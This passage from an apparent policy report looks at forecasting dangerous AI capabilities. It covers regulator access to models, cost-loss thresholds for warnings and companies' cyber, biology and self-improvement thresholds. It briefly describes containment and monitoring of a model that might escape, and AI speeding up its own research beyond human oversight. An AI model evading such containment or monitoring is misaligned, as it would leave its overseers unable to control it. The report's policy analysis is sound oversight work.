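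Thirty days is useful for finding dangerous abilities but adds little to a three-year forecast. The government can also subpoena documents, as the Federal Trade Commission has done with Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection case, reportedly asking for records of safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). But an investigation of past conduct is a poor substitute for regular data. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that Congress require developers to report their tests for dangerous capabilities.

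The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can also ask for a model's training compute under the AI Act. This is the figure most often missing from Costa's record of closed models.

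These powers are weakest before a model goes on the market, when there is also the least public information, because the act exempts research and testing at that stage. By mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, but some lawyers think the exemption puts such testing outside its powers, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, a company could use a model internally for a year without having to show it to the Commission.

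Britain has perhaps the most experienced state testers, but they have no statutory right of access to models. The AI Security Institute still tests the world's most capable models before release, according to the parliamentary exchange between Reed and Elmore (2026), in *USA*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, controls on internal use and adequate protection for whistleblowers.

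A British statute would help less than an American one, because most of the companies concerned are in the United States and China. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. The present arrangement also has an advantage, since companies may be more open with a scientific partner than with a regulator, but it works only while they want a partner. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

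### The case for secrecy

The committee soon reached the limits of its powers. In November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off.

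Anthropic gains from keeping its methods secret, but the argument for secrecy also has some force on safety grounds. If an early-warning body published details of how one company had doubled its pace, others could copy the methods, and everyone would have less time to prepare.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

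Confidential reading also has drawbacks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that deeper technical access gives better assurance but creates more ways for information to leak. Members of Parliament would need technical help to understand training data, and the public would still have to trust someone else's account of the result. According to PulseAugur, METR has suggested graded disclosure to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. It also sees a risk that disclosure rules would discourage developers from looking for dangers they would have to report. A body could limit this by requiring the same tests of every company, so that none could avoid a bad result by skipping a test.

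Byrne has the stronger argument. The risk of helping rivals justifies not publishing training methods, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a few security-cleared specialists. It is also a much weaker reason to withhold simple totals, such as the amount of compute used. Anthropic treats compute as sensitive, but a rival would learn far less from the size of a training run than from the methods behind it. Much of the rest could be published after a year, since competitors would probably have found many of the same methods by then.

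### A minimum data set

Benchmarks alone will not do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that they may not reflect how much research AI does in practice, or whether people can still oversee it, and propose tracking both. With that added, a body making three-year forecasts would need at least the following:

| Item | Frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the best internal model on a fixed set of tests, with agent software and token budget | Every three months | Companies, with reruns by the body |
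| Date when most staff could first use each new model | Each model | Companies |
| Training compute, including reinforcement learning | Each large training run | Companies |
| Division of chips between training, experiments, internal use and customers | Every three months | Companies, in confidence |
| Share of research tasks that AI leads, and how people check the work | Every three months | Companies, with inspection |
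| Labour uplift, with the same questions everywhere | Twice a year | Outside surveyors |
| Scores of a fixed group of open-weight models | Each new or revised test | The body |
| Size of the largest data centres, and chip sales | Every three months | Satellite images, power data, company accounts |
| Serious incidents and near misses | Within days | Companies and state testers |
| What firms let agents do without approval | Once a year | Survey of firms |
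| Probabilities for dated capabilities and for a slowdown | Every three months | Forecasting panel |

The body could collect four of these without any company's secrets: the open-model scores, the construction and chip data, the survey of firms and the panel's forecasts. The rest would have to come from a few developers. If five of them each supplied compute and test scores for three new models a year, the body would have 15 matched pairs after one year, compared with seven in Costa's entire record. Scores from the open-weight group would help link old tests to new ones, except at the top of the scale, where the body would also need the strongest closed models' scores on both versions.

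Repeating METR's study at five companies twice a year would occupy only about six people full time, so getting permission to inspect is a much bigger obstacle than cost.

Somebody also has to check the companies' figures. Satellite images and chip sales can reveal when a company greatly overstates its training compute, but not when it understates it, because the remaining chips might have been serving customers. To detect an understatement, inspectors would have to compare the declared total with the company's own records of how it used its chips.

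## When a forecast should become a warning

A forecast should become a warning when the predicted event is likely enough that people should start preparing. The threshold depends on what the preparation costs and how much damage it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have long used a simple rule for decisions such as whether a farmer should protect an orchard against frost. On average, preparing pays when:

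probability of the event > cost of preparing / loss that preparing prevents

Suppose a government could spend $200 million to replace vulnerable control equipment in power stations. If criminals got an AI able to attack that equipment, the replacement would prevent $4 billion of damage. The spending breaks even if the probability of criminals getting such an AI is 200/4,000, or 5%. At 10%, it prevents $400 million of damage on average, twice what it costs. At 3%, it prevents only $120 million, and the government should use the money for something else.

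Only the loss that preparing prevents counts. If the new equipment stopped just half of the damage, the break-even probability would rise to 10%.

Near the break-even probability, a small difference between forecasts can change the decision. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. A government with a break-even probability of 5% would have prepared if it had followed the experts, but not if it had followed the superforecasters.

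The rule is much less helpful for extreme dangers. If the preventable loss were $4 trillion, the $200 million would be worth spending at any probability above 0.005%. Nobody has a track record long enough to show they can tell 0.005% from 0.05%, so the decision depends mostly on whether the measure would work.

The rule also leaves out an option that governments often have, which is to wait for the next model's test results before deciding. Waiting makes sense if the results could change the decision and there would still be time to finish the work afterwards.

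### Missed dangers and false alarms

Suppose an early-warning body makes 100 forecasts about dangers like the one to the power stations. It gives 50 of them a probability of 2%, 30 of them 10%, 15 of them 40% and five of them 80%. If the body is well calibrated, 14 of the dangers will occur. The table shows what happens if the government spends $200 million after each warning and loses $4 billion each time a danger occurs without a warning.

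| The body warns at | Warnings | False alarms | Missed dangers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 10 | $41 billion |
| 40% or more | 20 | 10 | 4 | $20 billion |
| 10% or more | 50 | 37 | 1 | $14 billion |
| 2% or more | 100 | 86 | 0 | $20 billion |

Issuing a warning when the forecast probability reaches 10% costs the country least, even though about three-quarters of the warnings are false alarms. Waiting until most warnings would be correct would cost more.

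But people may stop listening after 37 false alarms. If half the power companies ignored the warnings, the total cost of warning at 10% would rise from $14 billion to $35 billion, and warning less often would be better. The body could protect its credibility by publishing a probability with every warning and using two levels of alert. American forecasters issue a hurricane watch when a hurricane is possible within 48 hours and a warning when they expect one within 36. For AI, a watch could call for cheap steps, such as listing the vulnerable equipment, and a warning could call for replacing it.

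### Danger thresholds and their tests

AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds in advance and list the safeguards required at each. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

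Hacking competitions gave early evidence that AI models were improving at cybersecurity. GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach the High level. But even a perfect score would not show that a model can break into well-defended real systems, so nobody could tell from these scores how far away the Critical level was.

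On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this judgement on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted the model's network access, monitored all the model's work as an agent and paused any internal use that did not yet meet the new controls. On 1 September the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

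"Cannot rule out" is a poor forecast because it is compatible with a probability of 5% or of 60%. It worked well as a trigger, though, because the company acted on it 25 days before being sure. Isolating a model for a few weeks is a small disruption compared with the damage a model that good at hacking could do if it escaped, so the break-even probability was low.

*Biology.* Anthropic has one threshold for AI that can help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for AI that can help with new weapons. According to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. The higher threshold now covers only AI that can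 replace scarce human experts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz worries that this leaves out other routes to a new weapon.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial, is the most direct test of whether AI helps novices. In a laboratory, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the whole set, a difference well within chance. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Across the individual tasks, the success rate with AI was an estimated 1.4 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6.

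OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching its High threshold for biology. The trial makes that warning look early but does not prove it was a false alarm, since its interval includes more than a doubling of the success rate. Companies had released several stronger models by the time the results came out in February 2026, so trials like this are better for checking old warnings than for producing new ones. A trial with novices also cannot show whether AI would help an expert design a new weapon.

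*Self-improvement.* Anthropic's CoBench test measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model scoring 85% could fully replace its research staff. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use, scored 62.8%. On Anthropic's capability index, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month's progress. A forecaster would get very different impressions of Model 2 from the two measures.

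METR had ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its own tests. These included a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a task that required Mythos to do open-ended research and write a report.

When tests of this kind saturate, companies rely on opinion. In February 2026, Anthropic's judgement that its models could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that emerged later. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

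### Lead time

People use up lead time, the interval between a warning and the event, by confirming that the danger is real, deciding what to do and doing it:

time to spare = lead time − (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after its first warning. The released model has safeguards against misuse, so many criminals would have to wait for an open-weight model with the same abilities. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on cyberattack skills, a comparable one should appear between January and April 2027, which would make the lead time from OpenAI's first warning five to eight months.

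OpenAI took 25 days to confirm the danger. If a government then needed a month to decide and the power companies needed nine months to replace their equipment, the response would take almost 11 months. The companies would finish three to six months too late. To be in time, the warning would have had to come between February and May 2026, before OpenAI had its test results, so it would have had to be a forecast.

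A government can recover some of this time by starting cheap steps before it is certain, as OpenAI did. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before attack skills spread. The window exists as long as open-weight models lag behind, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells the models that defenders would use. Because software is quicker to repair than equipment, the window is long enough for many software fixes but too short to rebuild a power station's controls.

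Sometimes the lead time is only days. In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). The first known break-ins came within five days. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

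Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Nobody had reported mass attacks by 26 October, but the precaution may still have been right. A short restriction causes little disruption, so it can be worthwhile even if an attack is unlikely.

No committee can meet, take evidence and reach a decision in five days. Website owners need to decide in advance who may take a site offline and how to install a fix overnight. They could have learned from a three-year forecast that AI would make such emergencies more common, though not what the specific PHP flaws would be.

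### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic's threshold for self-improvement is met when progress reaches, or is expected to reach, twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI automation of the research is a plausible cause.

Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning of something much larger. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it describes the real danger as automated research that compounds until effective compute grows by a factor of a thousand to ten billion within a year. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have much stronger security, complete logs of its AI development that AI searches for signs of trouble, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and in-house testers who find more weaknesses than outsiders do. It therefore has to predict when it will cross the threshold, because if it notices only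 afterwards, these safeguards will be late.

These were the main judgements in 2026:

| Date | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in public | AI had not yet doubled the pace |
| August | Anthropic, in its private report | Just under double, but plausibly more |
| September | Anthropic, on releasing Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times the old pace |
| Early November | Anthropic, in its stock-market filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
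| 5 November | METR | The models of mid-July had plausibly crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it |

Part of the disagreement comes only from using evidence with different cutoff dates. Anthropic's August report, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), assessed the models that existed on 15 July, while Cotra relied on METR's evidence up to October. Anthropic could have crossed the threshold between July and October.

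The public statement in August still left out the most useful information. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's main indicators pointed to a pace 1.97 times the old one. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Cotra's reading also depends on the wording of the two conditions. METR compared the present pace of 29 index points a year with an average of 15 between March 2024 and October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If that were 18 points a year, progress would now be only 1.6 times as fast. The second condition is ambiguous. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and that share alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. This falls short if AI alone has to double the pace, but is enough if AI only has to be a plausible main cause of a doubling.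 The word "plausibly" in Cotra's summary of the policy supports the second reading.

On METR's baseline, the central estimate is one index point a year short of a doubling, a gap far too small to measure. If METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is right, there was roughly a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled. The safeguards would be useful even if the crossing came six months later, so a false alarm would mean little more than Anthropic doing the work early. Even a low probability of a crossing was therefore enough to justify acting, and the company should have acted as though it had crossed the threshold in August, whatever its best estimate. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic is not close to having all of the safeguards and that they would not be enough anyway.

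Outside forecasts would not have given much notice either. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

Companies decide whether they have crossed their own thresholds, and can change those thresholds, even though crossing one would make their work more expensive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to its self-improvement and biological thresholds since the previous report. Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. That may lead to sensible decisions, but a government can't plan around a rule that might change just as it starts to apply.

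An early-warning body could set its own threshold as a probability, for example by issuing a warning once it estimates a 20% chance that AI has doubled the pace. To do this well, it would need reliable access to the evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has acknowledged it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

### Choosing canaries

If a doubling of the pace gives a year's notice or less, a body that wants three years needs earlier signs. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to find them. They named their signs after the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air. The method has three steps:

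1. Experts list the milestones on the way to an event, such as AI that can do most human work.
2. They draw a diagram together that shows which milestones depend on which others.
3. They choose as canaries the milestones that many others depend on.

Cremer and Whittlestone argue that surveys that collect only dates cannot show why experts disagree or what would change their minds, and that projects tracking AI progress rarely establish which of their many measures matter most. Their method is based on the idea that some advances make many others possible. For example, a few basic techniques for training neural networks with many layers led to fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

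Suppose the event to be warned about is an AI that can shut down a power station unaided. It would have to find unknown flaws, write attacks that exploit them and move through a network unnoticed. All three may depend on the ability to keep track of a long task. If so, that ability would be the canary, or early warning sign, and METR's time horizon already measures it.

The ability to keep track of a long task also helps with harmless office work, so a longer time horizon is a weak sign that a particular attack is near. The ability to write working attacks is a more specific sign, but it gives less notice. The body could issue a watch based on the first sign and a warning based on the second.

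The experts may also get the dependencies wrong. AI proved open mathematical results while it was still far from being able to organise a wedding, and experts thinking about human abilities could easily have predicted the opposite order. If AI reaches the event by a route missing from the diagram, the canary gives no warning. Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype, and their evidence that it can work is mostly past examples of one advance leading to others. The body should at least redraw the diagram whenever a milestone arrives out of order.

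Cremer and Whittlestone also want canaries to start a public debate, for instance in citizens' juries, so that people affected by AI have a say before it is too late to change course. Such a debate could work for a slow change such as the loss of call-centre jobs, but it would take far too long for a new cyberattack skill that anyone can download within months.

### Preparing instead of predicting

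Some planners think governments should spend less effort on forecasting and prepare for many possible futures. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a formal version of this approach called robust decision-making, in which planners test each policy against many scenarios and look for a policy that does tolerably well in most of them. Planners can use this method without agreeing on when AI will reach a given capability.

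The poor record of AI forecasts supports this approach, and many useful preparations don't depend on predicting when a capability will arrive. OpenAI lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among the old problems that AI makes worse. Fixing them also protects against human attackers, so it would be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving.

But no government can afford every preparation, so it still has to rank them. If it leaves one out, it is in effect betting that the danger is too unlikely to justify the cost. Forecasts make that bet explicit, and they can be useful even when they are vague. In this invented example, the last column gives the range of probabilities that forecasters consider reasonable over three years:

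| Preparation | Cost | Loss prevented | Break-even probability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster software repairs in hospitals | $50 million | $2.5 billion | 2% | 10–60% |
| New control equipment in power stations | $200 million | $4 billion | 5% | 2–30% |
| Retraining for call-centre workers | $300 million | $1 billion | 30% | 5–20% |

The hospital repairs are worth paying for at every probability in the forecasters' range, and the retraining scheme isn't worth its cost at any probability in its range, so a better forecast would change neither decision. It could change the decision about the power stations, because their break-even probability lies inside the range. An early-warning body should concentrate on that forecast. If it can't narrow the range before the power companies have to start work, the government will have to decide using the existing range.
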